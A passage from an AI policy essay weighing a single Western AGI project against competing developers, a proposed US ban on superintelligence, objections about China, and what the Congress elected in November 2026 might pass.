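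The main argument for a real merger is that it would make the winning system more likely to be safe. The simple race model described earlier, in which two equal firms reach 67% safety, illustrates the gain. Suppose five American developers of equal size face one foreign rival. The winning system then has a 55% chance of being safe. If the five merge and pool their resources, and safety still depends on the share of effort they devote to it, the merged project's system has a 78% chance of being safe. The overall chance is 73%, because the foreign rival may still win with a less carefully built system. If the rival government responds by building an equally large project, the overall chance falls to 67%.

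In *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson of the research organisation Forethought tentatively concluded that centralising Western AGI development would do more harm than good. They accept that it would end racing between Western projects, but find the effect on the race with China unclear. A larger lead might let the United States slow down, but a visible national effort might make China speed up. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), co-written by Alexandr Wang, now of Meta, warns that a rival might sabotage such a project rather than let it succeed.

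Centralizing AI development could strengthen or weaken security. The government would have fewer projects to guard and more reason to guard them well, but spies would try harder and earlier to get in. The government could also help several companies protect themselves without merging them.

Hadshar and Davidson worry most that a single project would concentrate power. It would have no Western competitor, outsiders would have less access to comparable AI, and it would probably be closely tied to the government. Anthropic could refuse the Pentagon two military uses of its AI and keep selling to everyone else. If the Pentagon had been running the only project, it would not have needed any company's consent.

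The consortium has an advantage over a national project because the several governments on its board could restrain one another. They would still share a monopoly, though, and citizens of countries outside the consortium would have no say.

A single project would also be a single point of failure. Anthropic discovered its break-ins only because OpenAI had disclosed its own, and with only one developer, nobody else could prompt such a search. Having a variety of models gives some protection, though it is limited because rival models share many errors. Governments can merge competing projects later if the danger grows, but they might be unable to break up a project that already has the only superintelligence. That is a strong reason to try an agency with a veto first.

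### A ban, and the Chinese objection

Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar find Amodei's plan far too weak. Their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, introduced in September, would permanently prohibit AI that surpasses human intellectual abilities and pause the development of advanced AI until comprehensive federal rules were in place. According to Common Dreams, Sanders compared the industry to a driver heading for a cliff, who should brake and not just slow down.

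A ban gives companies less room to argue that each new model is safe enough. But models already outperform people at some tasks and fail at others, so someone would have to decide when the ban applied to a model, preferably before its training was complete. That would require much the same tests, inspectors and legal powers as Amodei's scheme, and the main difference would be the pause.

Amodei rejects a pause partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. thezvi wants him to say whether he would support an indefinite pause that included every relevant country. The request is reasonable because, if he would support one, his disagreement with Sanders is largely about China.

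Critics who find the plan too strong also point mainly to China. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile opinion piece, objects that the law would bind only American developers. It cites an index on which Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro is 0.6 points behind GPT-6 Astra. The gap is larger on other measures, such as the Arena ranking, where Kimi came twelfth. Amodei himself thinks American frontier developers are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models.

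A lead of that size makes a limited slowdown possible. In the calculation above, a new model that doubles the speed of research loses 37.5 days to the wait, so five generations would use up about six months of the lead if Chinese developers did not slow down at all. Amodei would protect the lead by restricting exports of chips and Chinese access to data centres abroad. thezvi doubts that Chinese companies would push the frontier very far by themselves. If they are wrong, the agency would have to shorten the wait or accept that a less careful developer might get ahead.

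Hot Air also quotes a complaint that sample legislation from Anthropic classifies models as frontier if they use more than 10²⁵ operations, about 1% of what today's leading models use. That threshold is too low to define the frontier, but a threshold for revenue or research spending, like the one in the framework behind Anthropic's draft, would still exempt most small companies.

### The Congress elected in November 2026

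The new Congress is more likely to regulate AI than the old one, but Trump opposes binding rules and can veto them. With 56 senators, the Democrats need four Republicans to reach 60 votes. To override a veto, they would need 11 Republican senators and roughly 30 to 40 Republican representatives, since an override takes 290 votes in the House.

Rob Wiblin, who hosts a podcast for the careers charity 80,000 Hours, thinks 60 votes in the Senate are probably achievable for an AI bill. He does not see a two-thirds majority for rules strong enough to slow the race. In the meantime, he suggests that Congress could:

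- pass measures with wide support in both parties, such as protecting model parameters from Chinese theft and stopping chip smuggling;
- add money for CAISSI to a bill that the president can hardly veto, such as the annual defence bill;
- question or reject nominees for posts that deal with AI;
- make company employees testify under oath about unpublished safety tests and the models they are training.

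The funding for CAISSI matters most for a licensing scheme, because an agency with a veto but too few testers would either delay every model or approve models without adequate testing. Hearings would also help, because legislators can't set sensible thresholds without knowing what the companies have already built.

Wiblin expects that only another shock, at least as alarming as the attack on Hugging Face, would produce a majority large enough to overcome the president. He thinks supporters of regulation would then rally behind the slogan "ban superintelligence", and that many of the legislators would know little about AI. He therefore wants people to draft good bills now. Congress can move fast after a disaster. The Patriot Act, which greatly expanded government surveillance, became law 45 days after the attacks of September 2001.
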